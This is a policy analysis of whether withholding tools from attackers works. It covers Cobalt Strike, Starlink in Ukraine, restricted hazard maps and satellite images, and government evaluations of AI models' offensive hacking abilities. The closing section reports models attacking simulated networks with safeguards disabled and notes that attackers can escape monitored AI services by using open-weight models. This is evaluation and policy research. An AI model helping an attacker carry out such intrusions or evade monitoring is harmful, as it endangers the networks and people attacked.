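Cobalt Strike is a program that imitates an intruder inside a computer network. Companies buy it to test their defences, and its maker, Fortra, checks customers before selling it. Criminals and state hackers use stolen copies for real intrusions, including ransomware attacks on hospitals.

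In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and an association of health organisations obtained a US court order that let them disrupt servers running unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's security-testing tool. In June 2024 British police led an international operation that reported 690 internet addresses to the companies hosting them, and 593 were offline within the week. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

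Attackers had good alternatives to Cobalt Strike. Microsoft reported in 2022, before the court order, that both criminals and state groups were adopting Sliver, a free testing tool whose code anyone can download. Others used Brute Ratel, another commercial product that criminals had copied. Some attackers switched because defenders were getting better at spotting Cobalt Strike, so the campaign probably sped up a change that had already begun.

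Fortra was measuring abuse of its own product, and its 80% figure counts copies rather than intrusions. Ransomware gangs named more victims on their websites in 2023 than the year before, and the number did not fall in 2024. Attacks might have grown faster without the campaign, but harm clearly did not fall by anything close to 80%. Paying customers kept the product, so defenders lost almost nothing, and such a measure can be worthwhile even if it only inconveniences attackers.

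### How Russian units lost Starlink

The most informative recent case is the use of Starlink in the war in Ukraine. Starlink is a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, and soldiers can carry the small dish it requires. Both armies used it to communicate among their own troops, send video from drones and correct artillery fire.

SpaceX never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but Russian soldiers got it anyway. Dealers brought terminals in through other countries and activated them in the names of front people. *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* (Naber, 2026) reports that one occupied town had a shop selling them from 2024. A Ukrainian drone operator told Naber that by late 2025 his unit was finding terminals at nearly every Russian position, and that if it destroyed one, a replacement would be there by the next morning.

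Russian forces then put Starlink terminals on drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes the Molniya, a cheap plywood and foam drone with an average range of 30 kilometres. With Starlink, operators could steer such drones into moving vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the front, and Ukrainian jamming had little effect. On 27 January 2026, drones hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed at least five people. Many people believed Starlink had guided the attack, though the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov thought another kind of link was also possible.

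Ukraine and SpaceX responded in two steps. Around the start of February, SpaceX began cutting off any terminal moving faster than a set speed, which most reports put between 75 and 90 kilometres an hour. Ukraine's defence minister then announced a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX disconnected all the others in the country. Sources give dates for the cut-off from 1 to 5 February, probably because the steps overlapped.

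The official ban on sales and the list both aimed to keep the same tool from the same army. The ban failed because SpaceX could not reliably tell who was using a terminal once a dealer had resold it. The list worked much better because every terminal needed the company's permission each time it connected.

### The burden on Ukrainian users

The list was a form of vetted access that required some work from the people it was meant to protect. According to The Insider's *No connection*, Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals, only half of which had come through official channels. Soldiers registered theirs through a military data system, while civilians and companies used public service centres or a government website. BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) reports that private users had to give their personal identity numbers before SpaceX reconnected them.

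Some Ukrainian units also lost their connections. A soldier quoted in The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* said that military terminals had stopped working in some places because nobody had registered them yet. Officials updated the list only once a day. However, OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* reports that the great majority of Ukrainian users managed to register and that Ukrainian forces had no serious problems. That assessment came from Beskrestnov, whose ministry was running the scheme. None of these accounts includes the number of civilians who lost service or how long they waited.

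To get around registration, the Russian army also offered ordinary Ukrainians money to register terminals in their own names. Ukrainian officials said that Russians were blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into doing the same. Ukraine's security service warned that anyone who helped could go to prison for treason.

### Radios, cables and large dishes

Russian units switched to several other ways of communicating, none of which did everything that Starlink had done.

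| Substitute | What it could still do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld radios | Carry speech over 10–15 km | Ukrainians could listen in |
| Telephone and fibre-optic cables | Connect fixed positions | Slow to lay and easily cut by shelling |
| Wi-Fi relays | Pass an internet connection forward from the rear | Antennas had to stand high up, in view of drones |
| Dishes for Russian satellites | Give command posts internet access | Slow, expensive and hard to hide |
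| Mesh networks, in which drones pass on each other's signals | Steer some long-range drones | Needed many equipped drones in the air at once |

Kyiv Post's *Musk Shuts Down Russian Army Starlink Terminals in Ukraine* mentions unconfirmed reports that some commanders were sending runners with paper documents and memory sticks.

Several of these substitutes helped the other side. A Ukrainian soldier told BBC News that Russian plans became easier to understand once the Russians switched to radios. A military expert told The Insider that the large dishes often revealed where command posts were. Ukrainian drones attacked soldiers climbing to install antennas. An attacker can therefore lose more than the difference in quality between the two tools, a possibility the simple substitution model leaves out.

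Trying to regain Starlink access was also dangerous. Ukrainian volunteers set up a fake service that offered to reconnect Russian terminals. According to BBC News, they collected the details of 2,425 terminals and about $5,000 in payments, and Ukrainian forces then fired on many of the terminals near the front. One Russian channel claimed about 200 successful registrations through Ukrainians. Even if true, that is few compared with the thousands of terminals that lost service.

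### How much the loss mattered

The most quoted figure, a fall in Russian assaults, is weak evidence that losing Starlink reduced them. Ukraine's General Staff recorded 338 clashes on 1 February and never more than 200 a day over the following week. However, The Insider gives the average for January and February as about 180, so 1 February was unusually violent and some fall was likely anyway. The drop also came on 2 February, two or three days before Naber and OSW date the disconnection.

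Estimates for drones are not much firmer. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV* reports that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20–40% less effective in February, a figure from a single Ukrainian commander who spoke to a newspaper. A Ukrainian drone operator told BBC News that the Russians had lost half their offensive capacity, but another Ukrainian soldier said that drone attacks and shelling were continuing as before.

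The evidence about strikes far behind the front is better. Rubikon, the Russian unit known for them, had been publishing videos since late 2025, but The Insider found none of deep strikes from February. Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that Molniya drones had stopped attacking supply vehicles in the Dnipropetrovsk region. One would expect losing Starlink to affect these strikes most, because commanders can still send orders by radio, but no radio at the front can steer a cheap drone into a lorry 100 kilometres away.

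Other attacks increased. A Ukrainian military spokesman said that Russian forces in the Zaporizhzhia area were flying fewer small drones and dropping more glide bombs, which are much heavier and cannot chase a moving vehicle. Across the country, Welsch counted 290 missiles in February, up from 137 in January, and 181 long-range drones a night, up from 143. The loss of Starlink does not explain all of this increase. Welsch thinks Russia had saved up cruise missiles in January, and most of the long-range drones had never depended on Starlink. The glide bombs look more like a switch to a cruder tool, but nobody has shown whether they killed more or fewer people than the drones they replaced.

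Ukraine also gained ground, though estimates vary. The Insider gives one figure of more than 200 square kilometres in under a week and a cautious one of 49. A Ukrainian army spokesman disputed the larger number. *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), a report to the US Congress by the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve, gives a total of about 400 square kilometres for January to March, Ukraine's first net gain since 2023. American military intelligence judged that the loss of Starlink had "temporarily yet significantly degraded" Russian forces, but that Russia still had the advantage in most respects in March.

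### Whether Starlink was the cause

Nearly everyone who described the effects had a reason to exaggerate or deny them. Beskrestnov called the shutdown a disaster for the Russians, and a Russian general claimed his troops had used Starlink mainly to mislead the enemy. The most believable witnesses spoke against their own side's interest. Kitachayev (2026), in *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?*, quotes pro-war Russian bloggers who accused their own military leaders of hiding serious problems. The soldiers whose radio messages Naber heard were complaining to each other, although a Ukrainian brigade chose the recordings.

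Russian troops were also losing Telegram, a messaging app they used to share coordinates and drone sightings. Euromaidan Press' *Pentagon* (2026) treats this as a second setback for their communications. But according to Kolomychenko's *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (2026), the Russian government decided to slow the app on 10 February, and officials postponed the slowdown in the war zone. Ukrainian forces had begun their main attack on 8 February, and Russian complaints about communications had started even earlier. The slowdown may have made communications worse in later weeks, but it cannot explain the problems in the first week. Soldiers who lost Telegram that early had mostly lost it because they no longer had an internet connection.

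Other events at the front are harder to rule out as causes of Ukraine's advance. Ukraine had moved large forces to the area, and some of its soldiers credited the weather or planned troop rotations. SpaceX had cut off Russian units along the whole front, yet OSW reported on 10 February that Russian forces were still advancing near Sloviansk and had captured the town of Shakhove. Losing Starlink was evidently not enough to stop an attack. It seems to have helped Ukraine only where its units were well placed to take advantage.

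The claim about drones gained further support in October 2026, when Ukraine's own drones also began to lose their connection above certain speeds. They had escaped the February speed limit because they used Starshield, SpaceX's military service. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the connection began to fail above 160 kilometres an hour on 14 October, during a dispute between the American and Ukrainian presidents, and above 60–80 the next day. Kuragina's *Tethered to Starlink* (2026) reports that recorded hits on Russian equipment on the first day were 71% below the previous month's average. One commander said his unit had lost more than $1 million worth of drones in a single night.

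A single day's count can mislead, and a drone that loses its connection cannot send back video of a hit, so the number of recorded hits may have fallen more than the number of actual hits. Still, two armies lost the same kind of link eight months apart, for unrelated reasons, and both had trouble carrying out the same kind of attack. The episode also shows a danger for defenders who rely on vetted access, since whoever controls the list can remove them.

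### Later adaptation

In February, forecasts of how long Ukraine's advantage would last ranged from about two months to half a year. The commander Welsch cites expected stopgaps within one or two months but nothing as efficient as Starlink for three to five years.

Stopgaps arrived even faster than that. By 9 February, Beskrestnov was reporting mass deliveries of terminals for Russia's own satellites. Shelling had picked up again by the middle of the month, though Naber notes it mostly hit positions the Russians had mapped long before. Russian forces could fire as often as before but apparently could not find new targets as quickly.

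A closer equivalent took about nine months. Rassvet is a Russian network of low-orbit satellites, like Starlink. In November, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026) reported that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russian forces were already using it. The agency also said Rassvet was making strike drones more accurate and harder to jam (Militarnyi, *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine*, 2026). In December it said it had found Rassvet equipment in a Molniya, a cheap drone model that had also carried Starlink (Defense Express, *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations*).

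Rassvet remains much weaker than Starlink. *Russia's Starlink rival falls short* (Murdoch, 2026) cites the same agency's finding that none of the network's 30 satellites had reached its planned orbit. Russia has since launched a third batch, and *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Beskrestnov had given Ukraine six months to develop ways of jamming the system. All these claims come from Ukrainian officials, who want both to raise the alarm and to belittle the Russian programme.

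Russia had planned its Rassvet network before it lost Starlink, with launches due in December 2025, but the loss probably made the project more urgent. Rassvet may eventually leave Ukraine worse off in one respect. SpaceX could disconnect a Russian Starlink terminal, but Vivdych (2026), in *For years Ukraine could jam or switch off Russia's battlefield comms*, suggests that Rassvet may be the first Russian system that Ukraine can neither jam nor switch off. Attackers who leave a monitored AI service for an open-weight model escape control in much the same way.

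### How far an army resembles a terrorist or a criminal

An army at war rarely gives up because one tool has become harder to get, since it has a state's money and factories behind it and many other weapons. A burglar or an amateur hacker can stop. The Starlink case therefore probably understates how many ordinary criminals the loss of a tool would discourage.

In another way, the Starlink case makes denial look too effective. The Russian army needed thousands of working terminals, so a few hundred fraudulent registrations could not replace what it had lost. A terrorist cell might need only one, so a list that lets through one false user in fifty can cripple an army's communications and still fail to stop the cell.

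Armies also attack every day, so observers can see a change within a week. Terrorist groups attack so rarely that it might take years to tell whether they had switched tools, given up or were still preparing. Russian soldiers had to keep connecting to SpaceX's satellites, which gave the company repeated chances to refuse them, whereas someone who has copied a program or learned a technique can keep using it without anyone's permission.

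### What makes a substitute much worse

Cobalt Strike and Starlink differ most clearly in how hard it is to build an equivalent. A few programmers can write a tool for breaking into networks and give it away, and several had done so before the campaign began, whereas a satellite network requires rockets, factories and years of launches. When a rival product already exists, denying attackers one supplier's product mostly changes which one they use.

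The effect of losing a tool depends on what the attacker was using it for. Losing Starlink inconvenienced Russian officers giving orders, but it left drone operators almost unable to hunt vehicles far behind the front. A company that wants to know what withholding a tool would achieve should therefore identify the harmful tasks for which attackers have no good substitute. These may be only a few of the tasks they use the tool for.

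How much a restriction covers also matters, because attackers turn to whatever it leaves available. The closer that is to what they had, the less they lose. British car thieves could still find older cars without steering locks, and Russian dealers could always find another country from which to import Starlink terminals.

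## Maps, satellite images and hazard data withheld from planners

People preparing for a disaster often need information that an attacker would also want, such as which chemical plant could poison a town or which parts of a city are in ruins. The US government has restricted such information several times. For three of those cases, there is enough evidence to judge whether the restrictions kept much from attackers and what everyone else lost.

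### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

American plants that handle large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals have to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan. Part of the plan describes a hypothetical accident, often the worst one possible, and estimates its effects beyond the plant's fence. The EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000) puts the number of these plants at more than 15,000.

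Congress intended these scenarios for the public as well as officials. The EPA expected people who knew about a nearby danger to press the plant to reduce it, and designed an electronic form so it could post the plans online. The FBI objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for American plants to attack. The EPA therefore posted the plans without the scenarios, but people could still request electronic copies of them under the Freedom of Information Act.

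In August 1999, the US Congress closed that route for at least a year with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). The president had to assess how much internet posting would increase the risk of attacks and how much publicity would encourage plants to prevent accidents. The government then had to write a rule that made chemical releases less likely, whatever their cause. By that standard, a rule that prevented one attack but allowed two equally serious accidents would fail.

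One of the two assessments found that posting certain details would help criminals choose targets or make a release worse. The other found that publication would probably make accidents significantly rarer and less severe, and that people would use the information more if it was easy to get.

The evidence for that benefit came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the pollution that plants emit. News organisations used it to name the "worst polluters", and those plants then cut their emissions significantly more than others. Critics replied that the plants had other reasons to cut emissions, such as costs and clean-air rules, and that the comparison was between large plants and small ones. The agencies agreed that publicity was only one cause, but pointed out that even plants with fairly low emissions made larger cuts if they had received bad press. This is reasonable evidence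 that publicity influences companies. Publicity may do less to prevent accidents, because a plant can measure its emissions every year, but even an unsafe plant might go decades without a serious accident.

Several critics also complained that the agencies had not quantified the risk or the benefit. The agencies answered that they had no clear basis for estimating how likely an accident or an attack was, and that nobody could directly measure the effect of publishing information that was not yet public. Because the rule kept the scenarios off the internet, nobody could measure the effect of posting them there afterward either.

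### Reading rooms

Under the rule of August 2000, officials can use the scenarios to prevent, plan for and respond to accidents. Local planning committees and fire departments can show residents the scenarios for plants that might affect their area. Anyone can enter an address online and learn whether an accident might reach it, but not the name of the plant. The EPA also agreed to post less sensitive details, such as the safety systems a plant uses.

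To read the scenarios themselves, most people have to visit a federal reading room. According to the EPA, the government set up 55 of them across the United States and its territories. Visitors can take notes but cannot copy or remove anything, and they can see the scenarios for only 10 plants a month. At that rate, it would take one person 125 years to read the scenarios for all 15,000 plants.

An attacker therefore cannot easily compare plants across the country, but can still read about a plant they have already chosen by visiting a reading room in person. Responders lost little because they kept their access. Residents can still check the plants near them, with more effort. The public mainly lost the ability to compare plants. A newspaper cannot use the reading rooms to rank the country's most dangerous plants, although such rankings were the agencies' best evidence that publicity works.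 The law partly makes up for this loss by letting the EPA give the data to qualified researchers.

The restrictions have lasted for a quarter of a century. In late 2025 the EPA sought to renew its requirement that plants report their scenarios. PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules* still described 55 reading rooms, a ban on copying and a limit of 10 plants a month.

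### Testing maps for usefulness and uniqueness

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal agencies took many more documents off their websites, including maps, aerial photographs and descriptions of dams, pipelines and power stations. Officials had to decide what to remove quickly and with little guidance from their superiors. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the US military and intelligence services, asked RAND how officials should make these decisions. RAND's report, *Mapping the Risks* (2004), proposed three tests.

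The usefulness test is whether the information would help someone choose a target or plan an attack. To find out what attackers need, the researchers imagined attacks on infrastructure, military sites and cultural landmarks, based on the motives and habits of real groups. The uniqueness test is whether an attacker would struggle to get the same information elsewhere. If it is easy to get, withholding it achieves little or nothing. The last test is whether any gain in security outweighs the loss to the many people who use the information for other purposes.

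For *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, RAND surveyed 465 federal programmes and offices, searched more than 5,000 websites and picked out for closer study 629 datasets that seemed most likely to be sensitive. Only 6% of these, about 38, looked useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1%, six at most, looked both useful and unique, and Nextgov's *Rand* (2004) reports that those few were no longer online.

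Little of the geospatial information that the federal government published was uniquely useful to terrorists, because the government was rarely the only source. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) found more than 300 other sources of similar information, including companies, universities, local governments and foreign organisations. For example, one federal website showed the location of an offshore platform in California, but so did a commercial nautical chart and a county map. Public maps also tended to lack the detail and current information that an attacker would want.

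Open-government campaigners used the study to attack the removals. In *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security*, Moulton (2004) argued that the removals were unnecessary and unproductive, and that agencies had treated information as a threat without considering its benefits. The counts support most of this criticism, especially as RAND deliberately chose the datasets that looked most worrying. However, they also suggest that agencies were right to look closely at a handful. The counts don't measure how much harm each dataset could do, so one very dangerous dataset could matter more than 600 harmless ones.

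RAND's analysis also left out sensitive information that someone might create by combining several sources. In 2004 that took skill and patience, but AI agents can now search and compare large numbers of documents quickly. A dataset that is harmless alone may therefore be riskier today than RAND's tests suggest. Removing one federal copy would still achieve little if other copies, or the other sources needed, remained public.

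The tests are most useful for identifying information that there is no point in withholding. They help less with information like the chemical scenarios, which the government had found useful to attackers and which were probably the only national collection of their kind. In such cases the decision depends entirely on the third test, for which the agencies had no reliable numbers.

### Satellite images of the 2026 Iran war

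Unlike a map of a dam, a satellite image may lose most of its value to an attacker within days. A seller can therefore try to serve planners without helping attackers by delaying images rather than withholding them permanently.

Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, operates more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of the world's land once a day. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf. Planet then restricted access to its images in three steps, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026).

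| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 96-hour delay | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| About 10 March | 14-day delay | The same area, all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Indefinite hold on images taken since about 9 March | Iran and the wider conflict region |

Planet said the 14-day delay was meant to stop adversaries from using its images to target allied forces and civilians. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) reports that the company had consulted experts inside and outside government but presented the decision as its own. The indefinite hold, by contrast, followed a US government request to all satellite image providers. Planet said it would still release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. According to Ynetnews' *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely* (2026),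 the company expected the hold to last until the conflict ended.

Its main American competitor, Vantor, said the government had not contacted it. Vantor applied its own wartime controls, which can limit who may order new images or buy old ones.

The US government could have ordered companies to withhold the images instead of asking them to. American satellite companies need a licence, which lets the government restrict the distribution of their images to protect national security. The government has never formally used this power, known as shutter control. Since 2020, the rules have required any such restriction to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. An order as broad as the voluntary request, which covered much of the Middle East and had no end date, would have been hard to defend under that standard.

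### What Iran could see without American companies

CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, though secret use would be hard to detect. Some space specialists told Reuters that Iran might be getting commercial images through other countries.

Iran had alternatives to American satellite images. It published satellite images of its own strikes on American bases, and several news organisations reported that it was receiving targeting data from Russia and images from China. In May the US government imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images to Iran. American officials evidently believed that Iran had another supplier, so they could not have expected the hold on American images to leave it without any.

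The Washington Post's investigation of damage to American bases gives a rough idea of what Planet's images might have added. Its reporters started with the images Iran had published and checked them against other sources. They counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites. Ten of the structures, less than 5%, were visible in older Planet images but not in the images Iran had released. The real gain could be smaller, because Iran may have had more images than it published, or larger, because the Planet images available to the reporters covered only the first days of the war.

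Some people who accepted the security argument doubted that it justified an indefinite hold. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, agreed that adversaries should not be able to use commercial images for targeting but thought a two-week delay had solved that problem. After two weeks, aircraft, ships and mobile launchers may have moved, and permanent buildings already appear in images from before the war. A longer hold could hide slower changes, such as repairs and new defences. It could also make it harder for Iran to learn which of its strikes had worked, although Iran was already publishing pictures of more than a hundred successful ones.

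Lair suspected that the real motive was embarrassment. In Gohd's *'It probably will start a precedent'* (2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation similarly said that the hold seemed to affect what Americans could understand more than it affected the battlefield. The timing fits this theory, because satellite images had already contradicted official accounts of the war, but it fits the official explanation equally well, because Iran was attacking the bases in those images. The government agencies that CJR approached would not discuss the matter.

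### What journalists and relief agencies lost

On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed about 175 people. President Trump denied that the United States was responsible. Journalists used satellite images, many from Planet, to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and used videos to identify the missile as an American Tomahawk. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) notes that a US military investigation later reached the same conclusion, according to several news organisations.

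If the 14-day delay had been in force that day, reporters would have waited two weeks for the same pictures. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, told GIJN that such a delay mainly reduces how certain researchers can be early on. Benjamin Strick, another investigator, told CJR that independent evidence matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still dispute what happened. A delay long enough to frustrate an attacker would therefore also keep the images from journalists when they need them most.

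Journalists found substitutes, though most were less detailed or more expensive. Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, offers free images, but individual buildings are hard to make out in them. The French company Airbus sells sharper ones for a few hundred dollars each. Bellingcat used European radar data to map damage, and other reporters used weather satellites to trace smoke from burning oil depots. The Post's reporters had to rely on pictures from Iran, which had good reason to publish its successes and leave out its failures. The reporters checked 109 of 128 Iranian images against European ones, according to Kelevitch (2026) in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*.

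Relief agencies use satellite images to follow refugees, judge whether camps are safe and estimate how many people have lost their homes. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a New York Times opinion video that describes how US restrictions on these images hampered this work. For example, a tool that researchers built in 2023 to track destruction in Gaza uses both European images and sharper American ones. Without the American images, it is harder to tell what kind of building was destroyed.

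There is much less evidence of harm to relief work than to journalism. Reporters named stories they would have pursued with better images, but nobody has described a relief convoy that took the wrong road or a camp that went without supplies because Planet withheld an image. Some agencies may have obtained images through the case-by-case exception, while others may have planned with worse information without knowing what they missed.

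### Whether the hold has ended

Planet lifted the hold in early July, at least for a time. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) reports that the company restored access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March. BBC News used them to examine damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites. The release gave historians and investigators most of the images they had missed, but it came about four months too late for anyone who had needed the first ones to plan relief.

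By November, news outlets were again reporting restrictions. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported on 30 November that Planet had limited images at Washington's request and that the limits also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Two days later, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that several companies were restricting images of the Middle East. None of these reports gives a date on which Planet reimposed its limits, so it is unclear whether this was a new hold or the July release had been only partial. Planet did release at least one image of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September.

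The restrictions may become more formal. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce and co-wrote *Mapping the Risks*, objected that China could easily provide images of the same places. His objection applies RAND's uniqueness test, then 22 years old, to satellites.

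Some of the substitutes that journalists and relief agencies used have also become harder to get. Kelevitch reports that by 13 July the European Union was delaying images of the Gulf of Oman after a formal request from Washington. In November, Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) reported that the EU had confirmed restrictions on its images, and that an investigation had found a 24-hour delay over Gaza and the West Bank. Washington can ask its European allies to delay images, but it has much less influence over Iran's suppliers in China and Russia. If this continues, most of those who lose their substitutes will be people the restrictions were not meant to stop.

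Governments that depended on American images are also looking for other sources. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites, and Saudi Arabia has signed a defence pact with Turkey and Pakistan, both of which operate imaging satellites. Kelevitch points out that these satellites still depend on foreign designs, parts or launches. Even so, the American government will have less control over who sees which images in the next war.

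### How the three cases differ

| | Chemical scenarios | Federal maps | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible gain for attackers | A searchable list of targets | Usually very little | Recent views of bases and damage |
| Attackers' substitutes | Probably few for comparing plants nationwide | More than 300 other sources | Iranian and Chinese images, Russian targeting data |
| Substitutes for planners and the public | Official access, reading rooms and an address search | The same other sources, if people could find them | European images, often less detailed or more expensive |
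| Separability | Good for local planning, poor for national comparison | Rarely needed | Good for old images, poor for recent ones |

The chemical rule is the best-justified case of withholding, even though nobody knows whether it prevented an attack. Attackers would have struggled to build the same list themselves, and emergency planners kept the part they needed. Most of the removed maps showed information that was available elsewhere, so it hardly mattered whether anyone could separate out the harmless parts. The short delay on satellite images was a sensible precaution when the war began and nobody knew what Iran had. The indefinite hold was harder to justify, because it added little protection against an enemy that could get images from other suppliers, and the public lost a great deal.

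Planet might have done better to decide access by user, since it already knew who its customers were. SpaceX did this when it cut off Russian Starlink terminals but left registered Ukrainian ones working. However, a customer who has an image can pass it on. A relief agency could promise to keep recent images private and still use them to plan a convoy, but a newspaper has to publish its evidence to be believed, and Iran could then see the images.

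## Controlled tests of how much better tools help attackers and defenders

Withholding Planet's satellite images could deprive Iran only of whatever advantage they offered over the images it got elsewhere. Likewise, withholding an AI model deprives attackers only of its advantage over the nearest substitute, which researchers can measure by giving both models the same tasks. For many attackers, the nearest substitute is an open-weight model, because no company can refuse their requests or close their accounts.

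### How far behind the open-weight models are

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested AI models since 2023, published its first measurement of this gap in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or defeating weak encryption. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 normally take an expert with ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

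The second test used simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One network, The Last Ones, imitates that of a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best even when it was released. AISI has only a few such networks, so it puts less weight on this test. A model may also stall because it lost track of a long plan rather than because it lacked the skill for the next step.

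Across the two tests, open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. AISI's unpublished tests had found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used other organisations' data and gave a lag of four to eight months for general AI performance. The newer figure is therefore not an outlier.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices.

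| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model it matched on short tasks | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 |
| Cost per short task, open model | $6.12 | $0.28 |
| Cost per short task, closed model | $15.17 | $12.50 |
| Cost of a full network run, open model | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost of a full network run, closed model | $85 | $85 |

An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. The extra runs help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if every run stalls at the same step.

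AISI lists several limits. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The results do not cover biology or any other field. The simulated networks had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The lag describes how long open-weight models took to match the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made an unusually large jump in April 2026, and AISI does not claim that open-weight models will match it as quickly.

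A lag in months can also be expressed as a loss of capability for the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task a leading model can reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks 36% to 55% as long, so an attacker who has to switch to one loses roughly half the task length they could have delegated. The loss may have grown since, because the April models exceeded the trend.

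### Kimi K3

Within weeks, in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the next strong open-weight model, Kimi K3. AISI tested it together with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so only three months earlier, though it succeeded in six runs out of ten.

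The two institutes also asked the models to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any code they like. The best American models built exploits this serious for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

How long an attacker has to wait therefore depends on what they need. An attacker who would accept one success in ten against a badly defended network waited about three months, while one who needed working exploits for a well-built browser was still waiting. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reaches a similar conclusion from separate tests. Kimi K3 could solve kinds of task that closed models had first solved in early 2026, but closed models were clearly better at continuing a long operation after setbacks.

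The comparison makes withholding look more effective than it is, because the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, while ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. Kimi K3 may already be the better tool for an attacker who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards.

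### The hardest range

By the end of 2026, The Last Ones was too easy for the best closed models, and AISI had built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no route planted by its designers for the attacker to find.

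AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

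A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest fixes. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Zero Energy did not include cloud services, which most real companies rely on.

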